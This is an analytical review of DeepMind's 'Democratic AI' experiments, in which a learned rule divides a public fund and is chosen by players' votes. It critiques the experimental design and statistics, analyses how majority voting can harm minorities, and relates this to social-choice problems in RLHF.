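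All 61 referees had played in an earlier version of the study. Koster and colleagues gave them a tutorial, a 14-question quiz and three ten-round practice games with virtual players. After each practice game, the referees learned how many of the four virtual players had voted for them. They then repeated the instructions and the quiz and played a five-round refresher. The training took 30 to 60 minutes. The referees averaged 94.6% on the second quiz, so they evidently understood the game.

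The team used only (10, 4, 4, 4) groups. It explains that this condition and (10, 2, 2, 2) had been the most challenging for HCRM, and that the second is less interesting because tail players with 2 coins have few choices. But HCRM's vote share in (10, 4, 4, 4) groups, averaged over the four rivals in Experiments 2 and 3, was 60.0%, barely below the 60.5% to 61.5% in the three more equal conditions. The experiment therefore leaves out the only condition in which HCRM's share had been clearly lower, (10, 2, 2, 2), where it was 54.5%.

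The team's other reason for leaving out the (10, 2, 2, 2) groups is that simulations with virtual players found the liberal egalitarian rule to be optimal there. This conflicts with the supplement's simulated votes, in which HCRM won 51.3% of the votes against that rule in the same groups, because no rule could win more than half of the votes against an optimal one.

Speed could also have affected the vote, because HCRM can divide the fund instantly and players paid for a task of fixed length might prefer a referee who finishes sooner. The team therefore delayed HCRM's decisions, using response times from a pilot study with people. The delays turned out slightly too long, averaging 40 seconds compared with 33 for the human referees, so any preference for speed should have helped the humans. Faster referees also didn't win significantly more votes than slower ones.

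The journal version reports that 62.4% of the players voted for HCRM, and the preprint reports 63.3%. Of the 244 players, 25 dropped out without voting, which left 219 votes. Unlike in the earlier experiments, the team kept the groups with dropouts in its main analysis. Neither percentage matches a whole number of votes out of 219. The closest counts, 137 and 139, would give 62.6% and 63.5%. The team may have averaged the groups' vote shares instead of pooling all the votes, but it doesn't say so.

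The dropouts made little difference. In the 43 groups where everyone finished, HCRM won 107 of the 172 votes (62.2%, P < 0.002). The team used a binomial test, which treats votes from the same group as independent, so the real P value is probably somewhat higher.

The human referees responded less than HCRM to what players contributed. They were less willing to give the head player a very small share, and they didn't reward tail players enough for contributing most of the little they had.

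### How fair the contest was

The referees could take earlier rounds into account, which HCRM couldn't, and they had a lifetime's experience of fair and unfair treatment. Koster and colleagues therefore consider them a strong baseline.

The referees received only three vote counts before the refresher, while the designer had learned from about ten million simulated games. Koster and colleagues say that the referees' training otherwise precisely mirrored the designer's, but the designer trained against the liberal egalitarian rule, while the referees' practice votes came from comparisons with HCRM. The referees didn't know this. They were therefore practising against the opponent they would later face, but it was already very good at winning these virtual players' votes.

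The referees also had to make ten separate decisions, each in about half a minute, whereas the designer produced a fixed rule that treats the same contributions the same way every time. Players may find it easier to learn what a fixed rule rewards. A fairer test of human design would let people write a rule in advance, try it out and revise it, as Rockenbach and Wolff's students did over 70 days.

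The result also compares HCRM with the average referee. Some of the 61 referees may have been better than HCRM, but each refereed only one group, and at most four votes per referee is too few to identify them. A team that wanted to test HCRM against the best human rule could have held a competition among the referees first and entered only the winner.

Experiment 2 gives a rough benchmark for the human referees. In (10, 4, 4, 4) groups, the strict egalitarian rule won 29.7% of the votes against HCRM, the libertarian rule 33.3% and the liberal egalitarian rule 48.2%. The human referees won about 37%. These figures come from different players and have wide margins of error, but they suggest that the referees would have won more votes by applying the liberal egalitarian formula in every round than by using their own judgement.

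## What the learned rule does and why people liked it

Koster and colleagues could study how HCRM shares out money by recording its response to every possible set of contributions. This works because HCRM's network has no memory, so it always divides the same contributions in the same way. Nobody could tell how it shares out money by reading the network's thousands of weights.

### The rule as a surface

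In a (10, 4, 4, 4) group, the head player can contribute 0 to 10 coins and each tail player 0 to 4, which makes 1,375 combinations. To fit them on one chart, the team averaged over the tail players. One axis shows the fraction of the endowment the head player contributes, and the other shows the tail players' average fraction. These form a surface whose height, shown as colour in the published charts, is the head player's share of the fund. Each endowment condition has its own surface.

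Averaging the tail players' contributions hides part of the rule. If they contribute 2 coins on average, each may have given 2, or two of them may have given 3 and the third nothing. HCRM can treat these cases differently, but they fall on the same point of the chart. The article's description of the rule as a two-dimensional surface is accurate for the split between the head player and the other three, but not for how the rule divides the tail players' share among them.

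The rival rules have surfaces too, and their formulas give the head player's share in a (10, 4, 4, 4) group directly:

| Head player gives | Each tail player gives | Strict egalitarian | Libertarian | Liberal egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | Everything | 25% | 45.5% | 25% |
| Half | Everything | 25% | 29.4% | 14.3% |
| Everything | Half | 25% | 62.5% | 40% |
| Half | Half | 25% | 45.5% | 25% |

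The strict egalitarian surface is flat. The other two slope because a player who contributes more gets a larger share. Under both of these rules, the shares stay the same if everyone halves their contribution.

HCRM is closest to the liberal egalitarian rule, since it pays people roughly in proportion to the fraction of their endowment that they give. The main difference is that HCRM returned almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half their endowment. Koster and colleagues read this from charts in which each dot shows a head player, or the average of the tail players, in one game, so "about half" describes a pattern in the data rather than a cut-off written into a formula.

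HCRM always pays out the whole fund, so its rule can't be a fixed cut-off. If four players with equal endowments each contribute a quarter of their coins, the network has to treat them alike, and each gets a quarter of the fund. A low contributor loses out only when someone else contributes more. HCMD-zero, the team's second method, learned a similar rule.

The preprint also charts each player's return, which includes the coins he kept. According to the team, these charts show that HCRM gives head and tail players a strong incentive to compete to contribute more. A player who raises his contribution from below half to well above it gets a larger share of the fund and leaves the others with smaller shares. The libertarian rule creates no such competition, because nobody's payout depends on what the others do.

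The human referees in Experiment 4 produced a flatter surface because they responded less to contributions. Averaging across referees may explain part of this. If one referee pays nothing to people who give less than 30% and another pays nothing to people who give less than 70%, their average surface slopes gently even though each has a sharp threshold.

### Surplus and inequality

The team judged each rule's economic results by two measures. Surplus is the players' total returns divided by their total endowments. Each contributed coin adds 0.6 coins to the group's wealth, so

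surplus = 1 + 0.6 × (fraction of the group's coins contributed)

Surplus is 1 if nobody contributes and 1.6 if everyone contributes everything. How a rule divides the fund affects surplus only by changing how much people contribute.

The team measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, calculated from each player's total return over the game. For n players, the coefficient is the sum of the absolute differences between every two players' returns, counting each pair twice, divided by 2 × n² × the average return. If one of four players has everything, the coefficient is 0.75.

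Some simple cases in a (10, 2, 2, 2) group show how the measures can conflict:

| Case | Surplus | Gini |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody contributes | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| Everyone gives everything, libertarian rule | 1.60 | 0.38 |
| Everyone gives everything, liberal egalitarian rule | 1.60 | 0.00 |
| Only the tail players give everything, liberal egalitarian rule | 1.23 | 0.26 |

The third case is best on both measures, but it costs the head player money. If he responds by keeping his coins, the group ends up in the fourth case.

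Koster and colleagues conclude that HCRM achieved a more favourable trade-off between surplus and equality than its rivals. They plot the results with one dot per game and don't report each rule's averages, so the article doesn't establish how large the advantage was. They back only one surplus comparison with a statistical test, the one with the rational mechanism in Experiment 3.

### Why people voted for it

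The regressions and the survey both suggest that people voted for HCRM mainly because it paid them more. This raises the question of how one rule could pay most people more than several other rules did.

HCRM may have won votes because people contributed more under it, which left more to share. The regressions show no sign that voters rewarded high contributions for their own sake, but a larger fund can raise payouts and so win votes. Experiment 3 fits this account, because the rational mechanism favoured the tail players, discouraged the head player from contributing and lost the vote to HCRM. But the two rules also divided the fund differently, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the fund's size.

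HCRM also moved money towards the three poorer players, who had three of the four votes. This probably helped it against the libertarian rule, which preserves the original gap when everyone contributes the same fraction. But helping poorer players can't explain why HCRM also won about 60% of the votes against that rule when all four players started with 10 coins.

Penalizing low contributors might win votes. Suppose three players in an equal group give all 10 of their coins and the fourth gives 4, making a fund of 54.4 coins. The libertarian rule pays 16 to each of the three and 6.4 to the fourth. A rule that paid the fourth player nothing could give the others 18.1 each, and would probably win three votes to one.

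The votes don't establish that people in social dilemmas prefer rules that allow sanctions on free riders, though Koster and colleagues say the network effectively discovered this. The three players in the example would vote for the penalty just to get the extra 2.1 coins. Players did favour HCRM over the libertarian and liberal egalitarian rules by more than their payouts predicted. A taste for punishment could explain that, but so could other qualities of the rule.

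To test directly whether people voted for HCRM because it penalises free riders, the team could have added a threshold to the liberal egalitarian formula and held a vote between the versions with and without it, but they didn't. The closest evidence is the vote between HCRM and the liberal egalitarian rule, where most of HCRM's lead came from the equal groups. If people simply liked seeing free riders penalised, HCRM should have done better in the unequal groups too.

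People may also have learned to contribute more quickly under HCRM. They had ten rounds to work out an unexplained rule, and a steep difference between the payouts for low and high contributions is easy to notice. The University of Exeter (2022) announcement suggests that rewarding generous players was "perhaps encouraging others to do likewise". This is still conjecture, because the team charted contributions by round but reported no test of whether people learned faster under HCRM.

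### What the designer gave up by having no memory

The team gave the designer no memory so that its rule would be easy to understand, and a person can state the rule in a sentence or two. With a memory, payouts could have depended on everything that had happened before, and no single surface could have described the rule.

Koster and colleagues also argue that leaving out memory made the rule more transparent to players, who rated HCRM as more transparent or predictable than the rational mechanism and equal sharing. But those two have no memory either, so the ratings don't show that leaving it out helped.

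The other benefit they mention is privacy, because HCRM can't build up a record of what a particular player has done. That protection is limited, because the network still receives each player's endowment and contribution in every round, and the players see one another's contributions on screen.

The drawback is that HCRM can't respond to a player's record. The human referees could, and still lost, but they had little practice. The team's later work, in which the designer had a memory, provides better evidence.

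### A pool that can run dry

This later work is the common-pool study whose simulated games closely matched the human ones. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues published the final version, *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, in *Nature Communications* in March 2025.

The pool starts at 200 units. In each round, the designer offers some or all of it to the players, and each player decides how much to keep and how much to send back. Whatever they send back grows by 40% and returns to the pool, which can't exceed 200. If the pool reaches zero, the game is effectively over.

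If the designer hands out the whole pool, the players must return 1/1.4 of it, or about 71%, to keep the pool at the same level. They can then keep about 57 units between them every round. If they instead keep everything in the first round, they share 200 units and get nothing afterwards.

The team trained this designer to maximize the total amount that players kept over 40 rounds, without using votes. Its network had a memory and also observed the size of the pool. The training used virtual players that imitated people in 537 games, including 234 played under an early version of the designer. Because those 234 games showed how people reacted to a trained network, they made it easier to predict reactions to the next one.

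The rival rules were mixtures of equal sharing and sharing in proportion to what players last returned. If R is the pool, cᵢ is what player i returned in the last round and C is what all four returned, then

offer to player i = w × R / 4 + (1 − w) × R × cᵢ / C

When w is 1, everyone gets the same offer, and when w is 0, offers are fully proportional. Proportional sharing rewards people who replenish the pool, but a player who returns nothing gets nothing in the next round, so he has nothing to return and gets nothing in any later round.

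### Four experiments

In Experiment 1, 640 people played in 160 groups, 40 under each of four rules. Under equal sharing, 5% of the games reached round 40 with all four players still receiving money. An even mixture of the two principles (w = 0.5) raised this to 30%. Under proportional sharing, 60% of games lasted to the end with at least one player, but none did so with all four, and the Gini coefficient was just under 0.4.

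Players kept about 150% more money (the surplus) under the trained designer than under proportional sharing, the best of the three rivals. The trained designer's Gini coefficient was just over 0.2. Inequality was even lower under equal sharing and the even mixture, but mostly because everybody ended up with little. Under the trained designer, 65% of the 40 games lasted to the end and, according to the article, 55% "of these" still had all four players. The 55% probably refers to all 40 games, since that gives exactly 22 games, while 55% of those that lasted would be 14.3.

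The designer often cut players off, but usually for only one to five rounds, and then brought them back with a more generous offer. It also shared more equally when the pool was full. The team confirmed this in simulation by giving the network false pool sizes. When the reported size was 90% below the true one, the network behaved much like the proportional rule, and when the reported size was too large, it shared more equally.

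Koster and colleagues describe the exclusions as temporary sanctions on defectors, meaning players who don't give back. But a chart in the supplement to their 2024 preprint shows that the network also excluded some players who had just returned a sizeable amount. Those players may well have found its decisions arbitrary.

The team then wrote a simple rule of its own that imitated the designer's main habit. It kept the formula above but let w depend on the size of the pool:

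w = (R / 200)²²

The exponent is 22 because that value produced the most surplus in simulations with the virtual players. With a full pool, w is 1 and everyone gets 50 units. w falls to 0.32 at 190 units, 0.10 at 180, and almost zero at 150. A player who returned nothing in the last round is therefore offered about 4 units from a pool of 180 and less than a tenth of a unit from a pool of 150.

In the simulations, it was important to readmit players late. If a rule brings players back while the pool is still small, they get too little to participate properly. Players can return only whole units, so a player who receives less than 1 unit can't return anything.

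Experiment 2 compared the trained designer, the hand-written rule and proportional sharing, with 40 new groups each. The designer and the hand-written rule both produced significantly more surplus than proportional sharing, with no significant difference between the two. The hand-written rule led to less inequality than the other two.

For Experiment 3, the team retrained the virtual players and the designer on 990 games and recruited 80 groups to play under the new designer and 80 to play under the hand-written rule. Players earned more under the new designer (P < 0.05), but inequality was again higher (P < 0.001). They still preferred the hand-written rule, rating it fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and were more willing to play under it again.

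These ratings are weaker evidence than the votes for HCRM, because each person had played under only one of the two rules. The instructions also favoured the hand-written rule. The team told people playing under it how offers would depend on the pool and on what they returned, but told those playing under the designer's rule only that the manager aimed to make everyone as much money as possible. Some of the difference in ratings may therefore be due to the explanations rather than the rules.

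People preferred a different rule to the one that earned them the most. A designer that maximises total income therefore may not win a vote, which is an argument for training on votes directly.

Experiment 4 tested whether the results would last. Eighty groups each played three games in a row, half under the retrained designer and half under proportional sharing with fuller instructions. Each game lasted at least 25 rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after every further round. Groups under the designer earned more in all three games. Their surplus grew from the first game to the third, while the surplus under proportional sharing fell. People were evidently still adapting after 25 rounds, so ten rounds under HCRM may have been too few to show how the rule would work in the long run.

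The study also gives some evidence on what HCRM lost by having no memory. The team trained another version of the common-pool designer without memory and tested it on 40 groups, where it was only slightly less effective than the main version. The hand-written rule, which uses only the current pool and the last round's returns, matched the first designer's surplus. A long memory therefore added little in this game, but the size of the pool carries some information about the past, and HCRM had nothing comparable.

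### Readable rules for larger networks

Oin, Zou and Wang (2026) tried a similar approach with many overlapping pools in *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*. They simulated networks of 50 members, with no human participants. Each member was at the centre of a pool shared with their neighbours and either contributed or didn't. Members tended to copy neighbours who were doing better, and anyone who became too poor could no longer contribute.

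Equal sharing drove cooperation almost to zero. Proportional sharing kept about half the members contributing, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.65. The researchers trained a neural network to divide the pools so as to maximise average wealth. In networks where a few members have many neighbours, the trained model raised cooperation to nearly 100%, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.3.

They then approximated the trained network with a mixture of three principles: share equally, share in proportion to contributions, and give the money to the member at the centre of the pool. The weight on each principle depends on how wealthy the pool's members are and how many neighbours the central member has. For instance, in pools around well-connected members, the money is split more equally when the pool's members are rich.

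This readable rule held up better than the neural network it came from when both were tested on newly generated networks for 20,000 steps, instead of the 200 used in training. The rule kept cooperation high on all four types of network, while the neural network's results got worse on two. Simplifying a learned rule can therefore make it more reliable as well as easier to understand, perhaps because the simple version leaves out quirks the neural network picked up in training.

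The simulated members can't resent a rule or vote against it, so the study provides no evidence about what people would accept. The study also relied heavily on earlier human design, because the network partly imitated hand-written "teacher" rules during training. Oin and colleagues counted a training run as successful if more than 90% of members cooperated. None of the eight runs without teachers succeeded, nor did any of the eight that used equal and proportional sharing as teachers. Seven out of eight succeeded when the researchers added a version of the rule that Koster and colleagues had written by hand.

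## What majority preference does to minorities

An old objection to majority rule is that a majority can vote to take what it likes from everyone else. The same objection can be made to a network that learns to win votes.

In *The Federalist Number 10* (1787), an essay in favour of the proposed US Constitution, James Madison defined a faction as a group of citizens whose shared passion or interest is "adverse to the rights of other citizens". He argued that everyone else can outvote a minority faction, but that popular government allows a majority faction to sacrifice both the public good and other people's rights.

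Alexis de Tocqueville, in *Democracy in America* (1835), agreed that all authority comes from the will of the majority, but he denied that this gives a people the right to do anything it wants. He thought Americans tolerated so much majority power because every party hoped to use it one day. The head players in the DeepMind game had no such hope, because they knew that endowments would stay the same for all 34 rounds.

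In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), John Stuart Mill warned that a poor majority might make the rich pay an unfair share of taxes, or even all of them. In *A Rational Theory of the Size of Government* (1981), Allan Meltzer and Scott Richard explained why a majority might limit how much it redistributes. In their model, everyone pays the same tax rate and receives the same lump sum, and the voter with the median income decides the rate. A few very high incomes pull the average above the median, so this voter gains from some redistribution. But people work less as the tax rises, which leaves less to redistribute, so even a selfish median voter doesn't want to tax everything away.

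### Dividing a fixed pot

The rich lose this protection when the amount of money doesn't depend on what anyone does. Suppose four players vote on how to divide 24 coins, and each votes for whichever proposal pays him more.

| Proposal | Player A | Player B | Player C | Player D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | 17 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Proposal 2 takes everything from player D and beats equal shares by three votes to one. Proposal 3 beats proposal 2 by the same margin, and proposal 4 beats proposal 3. But equal shares beats proposal 4, also by three votes to one, so the voting could cycle forever.

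No other division would end it, because the other three can always vote to split whatever coins a player holds.

This is a Condorcet cycle. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that such cycles can arise even when every individual's preferences are consistent. They make majority decisions unstable, which can help a minority. Player D gets nothing under proposal 2, but he can win back a share by offering A and B a better deal at C's expense.

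### Why the tournament had no cycles

Koster and colleagues found no cycles in simulated elections among nine rules. One likely reason is that there were so few rules. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) studied voters who rank options partly at random. With at least three voters, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of options grows. With four voters, the chance that one option beats all the others falls roughly in proportion to the number of options.

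The nine rules also formed a regular grid rather than a random set. The virtual voters cared mainly about one of the grid's two dimensions, how much a rule paid players for their own contributions. Cycles are less likely when voters broadly agree on what makes one option better than another.

Another reason is that all nine rules could distinguish players only by their endowments and contributions. None could pay player D nothing just because he is player D, as proposal 2 does. If everyone in a (10, 4, 4, 4) group contributes everything, each rule has to pay the three tail players the same amount, so the rules can differ only in how much the head player gets. The tail players all want him to get as little as possible. A rule that pays him nothing therefore beats every other, and there is no cycle.

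The head player can't escape as player D did, because no rule lets him offer one tail player a special deal. Treating every seat alike protects people from arbitrary discrimination, but here it also makes the majority permanent.

Cycles could return in groups where every player has a different endowment, such as the (10, 9, 8, 3) groups in the pilot data. A rule could then single out any player by endowment without using seat numbers.

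The virtual players' votes were also probabilistic, but this prevents cycles only when the rules are nearly tied. In a near tie, the rule with the larger sum of relative payouts wins more expected votes, and sums can't form a cycle. Larger stakes still allow cycles. Suppose the payouts in the table above are for each of ten rounds, and all four players have endowments of 10. The study's voting formula still gives each winning proposal between 2.7 and 2.9 of the four votes. Every contest would be practically a tie only if the amounts were much smaller, say a hundredth as large. The small number of rules and the equal treatment of seats are therefore better explanations.

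### The minority in the study was rich

Koster and colleagues raise the problem of the "tyranny of the majority". They argue that it is less acute in their game because they chose endowments to match plausible real income distributions, in which "the disadvantaged inevitably outnumber the advantaged", but they acknowledge that the method could favour a majority over a minority elsewhere. Balaguer and colleagues list "dictatorship of the majority" among the limitations of HCMD-zero, and Tacchetti and colleagues warn that simple majority rule can disenfranchise people with legitimate minority views.

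The reply has some force, because a majority of poorer players is unlikely to vote for more inequality. But the objection applies to anyone who can be outvoted, and in every unequal group that person was the head player. The article charts head and tail players' votes separately, but the published counts combine them, so they don't show how often the head player disliked the rule the others preferred.

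The head player was protected mainly because the others needed his money, and head players stopped contributing when the rational mechanism neglected them. If the fund in a (10, 2, 2, 2) group had been a fixed 25.6 coins, the designer would have had no such reason to pay him. Under the voting formula, a rule that gave his share to the three tail players would win almost all of their votes against the liberal egalitarian rule. His protection depended on his usefulness to the majority, so it was much weaker than a right to fair treatment.

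The claim about the disadvantaged also fails for some kinds of disadvantage. Most people earn less than the mean income, but in a rich country the poor may be a small minority, as disabled people and many ethnic groups are. These groups often have little they could withhold that the majority would miss.

### Three rich players and one poor one

The study reports no votes from groups in which the poorest player was outnumbered by richer ones, but its voting formula shows what could happen. Take a group with endowments (10, 10, 10, 2) where everyone contributes everything. The fund is 51.2 coins, and the liberal egalitarian rule pays 12.8 to each player. A new rule pays the poor player a different amount and splits the rest equally among the three rich players. Over ten rounds, the formula gives these results:

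| Poor player's payout per round | Each rich player's payout | Expected votes for the new rule, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 13.2 | 12.7 | 2.30 |
| 12.8 | 12.8 | 2.00 |
| 12.4 | 12.9 | 1.70 |
| 11.3 | 13.3 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 13.7 | 2.36 |
| 6 | 15.1 | 2.88 |
| 0 | 17.1 | 2.99 |

Near a tie, the formula again favours the player with the smaller endowment. Paying him 0.4 coins more than the rival rule does raises the expected vote from 2.00 to 2.30, and paying him 0.4 less lowers it to 1.70. But at 0.4 less, the chance that he votes for the new rule is already only about 6%. Taking more from him can hardly lower that chance, and every coin taken makes the rich players more likely to vote for the rule, so the most popular rule pays him nothing.

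Training might not reach that rule, because it adjusts the designer in small steps. A designer that started near equal payouts would probably stop at about 13.2 coins for the poor player. One that started by paying him 12 coins would gain votes by paying him less and less. The poor player's payout could therefore depend on where training started.

He could respond by keeping his coins, as the neglected head players did, but this would hardly affect the others. A head player in a (10, 2, 2, 2) group who withdraws removes 62.5% of the potential fund, while this player would remove 6.25%. Each rich player would still receive 16 coins, and the rule would still win 2.97 expected votes against the liberal egalitarian rule. The poor player would end each round with the 2 coins he kept instead of 12.8. Still, being able to refuse to contribute gives him some protection that taxpayers usually lack.

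In this group, the libertarian rule would also win 2.97 votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, which won the team's tournament. It pays the rich players 16 coins each and the poor player 3.2. The team's result therefore seems to be egalitarian partly because of who voted. With a rich majority, the same training goal could favour a rule that preserves inequality.

These figures assume that people vote only for their own relative payout and that the rich players always contribute everything. Real players might be kinder, as Colasante and Russo's were where inequality was greatest. HCRM might also treat the poor player well, since it broadly pays people according to the fraction they contribute. But it trained only on groups with one 10-coin player and three others with equal endowments, so its behaviour in this group is hard to predict. Training a new designer on groups with a rich majority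 is the greater risk.

The team may already have relevant evidence. The pilot data include 300 games in (10, 9, 8, 3) groups, which have one poor player and three much richer ones, and some pilot players voted twice. Neither version of the paper reports how people voted in those groups.

### Ways to protect a minority

Koster and colleagues suggest changing the training score to protect minorities, much as laws do. In the preprint, they mention combining votes with hard or soft constraints that encourage fairness or protect particular groups, without recommending or rejecting this. They didn't train such a version.

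The table shows how several possible scores would divide the 51.2 coins in the (10, 10, 10, 2) group, with the liberal egalitarian rule again as the rival. The results hold if training finds the best division for each score and everyone keeps contributing.

| Training score | Poor player's payout | Each rich player's payout | Expected votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected votes, as in the study | 0 | 17.1 | 2.99 |
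| Expected votes, with a floor of 6 coins | 6 | 15.1 | 2.88 |
| The lowest of the four players' chances of voting for the rule | 12.8 | 12.8 | 2.00 |
| Chance of winning at least three votes | 0 | 17.1 | 2.99 |
| Chance of winning all four votes | 13.1 | 12.7 | 2.29 |
| Total coins | any amount | any amount | varies |
| Sum of the logarithms of payouts | 12.8 | 12.8 | 2.00 |

The designer could first pay every player a minimum and then divide what remains. In this group, a minimum of 6 coins would lose the designer only about a tenth of a vote. But the poor player would get the 6 coins whether or not he contributed, so he would have no reason to contribute. The researchers would also have to choose the size of the minimum.

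The floor could instead guarantee that everyone gets back at least what they put in. The fund always covers this because it is 1.6 times the contributions. Head players would then never lose money by contributing. But the poor player would be sure of only 2 coins out of 51.2, and the designer could no longer penalise low contributors as HCRM does. Floors have some experimental support, since most groups of people in Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey's study chose one, but none of the Democratic AI experiments included one.

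A designer could give priority to the worst-off by raising the lowest of the four players' chances of voting for its rule. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) describes similar methods in AI training, which maximise the satisfaction of the least satisfied group. With a fixed fund, one player can gain only if another loses, so the best the designer can do is copy the rival's division. The choice of rival then matters even more. If the rival were the libertarian rule, the designer would leave the poor player with 3.2 coins.

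The team could avoid this by adding a penalty to the score whenever the lowest payout is small, regardless of the rival. But a large penalty would push the designer towards equal sharing, which encourages free riding.

A supermajority rule requiring three votes out of four would not protect the poor player, since the three rich players can supply those votes. In larger groups, a proposal to take one person's money can win every vote but his, so only requiring unanimity protects each individual.

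To train for unanimity, the designer could maximise the product of the four players' chances of voting for its rule. If any one of these chances is close to zero, so is the product, which means the designer can't ignore any player. But requiring unanimity lets one person block a change everyone else wants. The rich head player in a (10, 2, 2, 2) group, for example, could refuse any redistribution. Even the best division in the table would win all four votes only about 9% of the time. The study's published vote totals can't show how HCRM would do under such a requirement.

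Majority voting ignores how much each player stands to gain or lose. When a rule takes the poor player's 12.8 coins, each rich player gains only 4.3, but each of their votes counts as much as the poor player's. A score for redistribution rules could give more weight to people who have more at stake.

It is difficult to learn this from votes. Halpern and colleagues explain that if each person makes a single choice between two options, a group that doesn't care can look exactly like one that is evenly split between strong opposing preferences. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculated how costly the missing information can be in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. They assume that people choose according to a logistic curve, as the virtual players do, with a number β for its steepness. If each person makes only one comparison, then in the worst case the best achievable average utility is at least

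(β / 2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

times what any method can guarantee. When β is 5, a person with the strongest possible preference chooses accordingly 99.3% of the time, and the ratio is about 2.5. Any method could then end up with only 40% of the best possible average.

Players in Experiments 2 and 3 voted only once, so their votes don't show how strongly they preferred their choice. According to Halpern and colleagues, a second comparison from each person can provide much of this information under certain conditions, and the time people take to choose may also help. Researchers could ask people how strongly they feel, but people who knew that their answers affected the result would have a reason to exaggerate. In the investment game, researchers can see how many coins each player stands to gain or lose, but they would still have to decide whether a coin matters more to a poor player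 than to a rich one.

A total welfare score that counts every coin equally is the same however the fund is divided, so it does not protect the poor player. It only encourages contributions, which the libertarian rule already does.

A common alternative is to add up the logarithms of people's payouts, which ranks divisions in the same order as multiplying the payouts together, a measure called Nash welfare. Halpern and colleagues compare an option that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are the same, but multiplying the utilities of one person from each half gives 4 for the first option and 3 for the second, so Nash welfare is higher under the first. Balaguer and colleagues used a sum of logarithms to evaluate HCMD-zero, but not to train it. Researchers who use either version of total welfare are again choosing a formula for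 what is good, a choice the votes were supposed to make unnecessary.

In the common-pool study, the DeepMind team tried maximising a total with real people. Players earned more under the designer than under a hand-written rule, but they preferred the hand-written rule.

### Majorities in the training of language models

Developers of language models also have to combine conflicting preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to give higher scores to the answers they prefer. Developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls the formula for learning from these comparisons a "hidden ballot box" because it combines people's choices much as a voting rule does. But developers rarely choose the formula as a voting rule. According to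 *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), existing methods treat disagreement as noise instead of as a real conflict between people's views.

Halpern and colleagues explain that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough reward model, the usual method acts as a voting rule that ranks answers by their Borda score, the probability that a random person prefers an answer to a random alternative. But many developers first replace people's individual choices on each pair of answers with the majority's choice. The method then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many others they beat in a majority vote.

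The choice of voting rule can decide whether a minority has any influence. Suppose 51 people rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and 49 rank them B, C, A. A wins under the Copeland rule because it beats each of the others by 51 to 49. B wins under the Borda rule because people prefer it in 74.5% of comparisons with the other two, against 51% for A. B is the first choice of the 49 and the second choice of the 51. Developers who record only the majority's choice in each comparison discard the information that would have led to this compromise.

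The DeepMind team chose the winner of its tournament by total votes against all opponents, which is essentially the Borda rule. The liberal egalitarian rule beat every opponent, so the Copeland rule would have chosen it too. But the team trained the designer against that rule alone, so the training did not reward finding a compromise that would do well against many rivals.

A reward model gives each answer a single score, so, as Liu and colleagues proved, it can represent people's majority preferences only if those preferences contain no cycles. One alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce answers that people prefer to those of any competing model. It often does this by having the model compete against versions of itself, as HCMD-zero does. If there is a cycle, the trained model can choose among several answers at random.

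With the four proposals for dividing 24 coins, this could mean choosing each with 25% probability. None of the four would win more than half the votes on average against that lottery. Player D, who gets nothing under proposal 2, would receive 3.75 coins on average. Gölz and colleagues found that Nash learning gives the best possible worst-case guarantee for average utility when each person makes one comparison, while the guarantee for RLHF is at best about half as good when β is large.

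Liu and colleagues present this randomness as a way to preserve minority preferences, but they also prove that it occurs only when no answer beats every other by a majority. If 60% of people prefer one of two answers, a fully trained model will always give that answer, even though 40% prefer the other. Nash learning can help people whose allies change from one question to the next. It would not help a permanent minority, such as the head player in a (10, 4, 4, 4) group dividing a fixed fund, because the tail players always agree.

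Other methods are meant to give every group some influence. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* aims to reflect groups in proportion to their size, and *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) offers a way to train for social goals other than total welfare. Such methods can require much more data. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) describes one that correctly maximises the average across user types, but it needs every type to judge the same answers and can learn only from cases where all types agree. Developers haven't settled on any of these approaches, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that some links between AI training and voting theory are still at the preprint stage.

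## Whether winning such a vote makes a rule democratic

Another objection to Democratic AI is that a rule can be popular without being democratic, even if it protects minorities. In *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, a comment published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* later in 2022, Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh objected to the word "democratic" and called the method "essentially experimental economics coupled with machine learning". They didn't dispute the results, and they allowed that the research might be important and of high quality.

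The critics made similar complaints about other projects, including the AI Economist, whose developers had linked open-source code to democratising policymaking. They worry that people who see such labels without knowing the background will think the labels refer to democracy in general. That misunderstanding could make it easier to hand political decisions to technical experts and involve citizens less.

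### What the vote leaves out

The economist Joseph Schumpeter saw democracy as competition between leaders for votes. In his account, the people choose a government and let it govern, and leaders have a reason to govern well because they can lose the next election. The DeepMind players chose a rule, but nobody was accountable to them for how it worked. Sætra and colleagues add that governing requires strategic decisions, which a fixed rule can't make. If a crisis reduced the growth factor from 1.6 to 0.9, so that every contribution lost money, a government could suspend the scheme, but HCRM would keep dividing the fund in the same proportions.

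Experiment 4 came closer to Schumpeter's model, because the human referees competed for votes and could change their approach during a game. But players judged each referee only once, without knowing who it was.

The political scientist Robert Dahl built on Schumpeter's account by adding organised groups, such as unions and campaigns, which give policymakers information that they can't get from an election result. The DeepMind procedure gave players no way to organise. The three tail players in a (10, 4, 4, 4) group shared an interest, but they couldn't agree to withhold their coins until they got a better rule.

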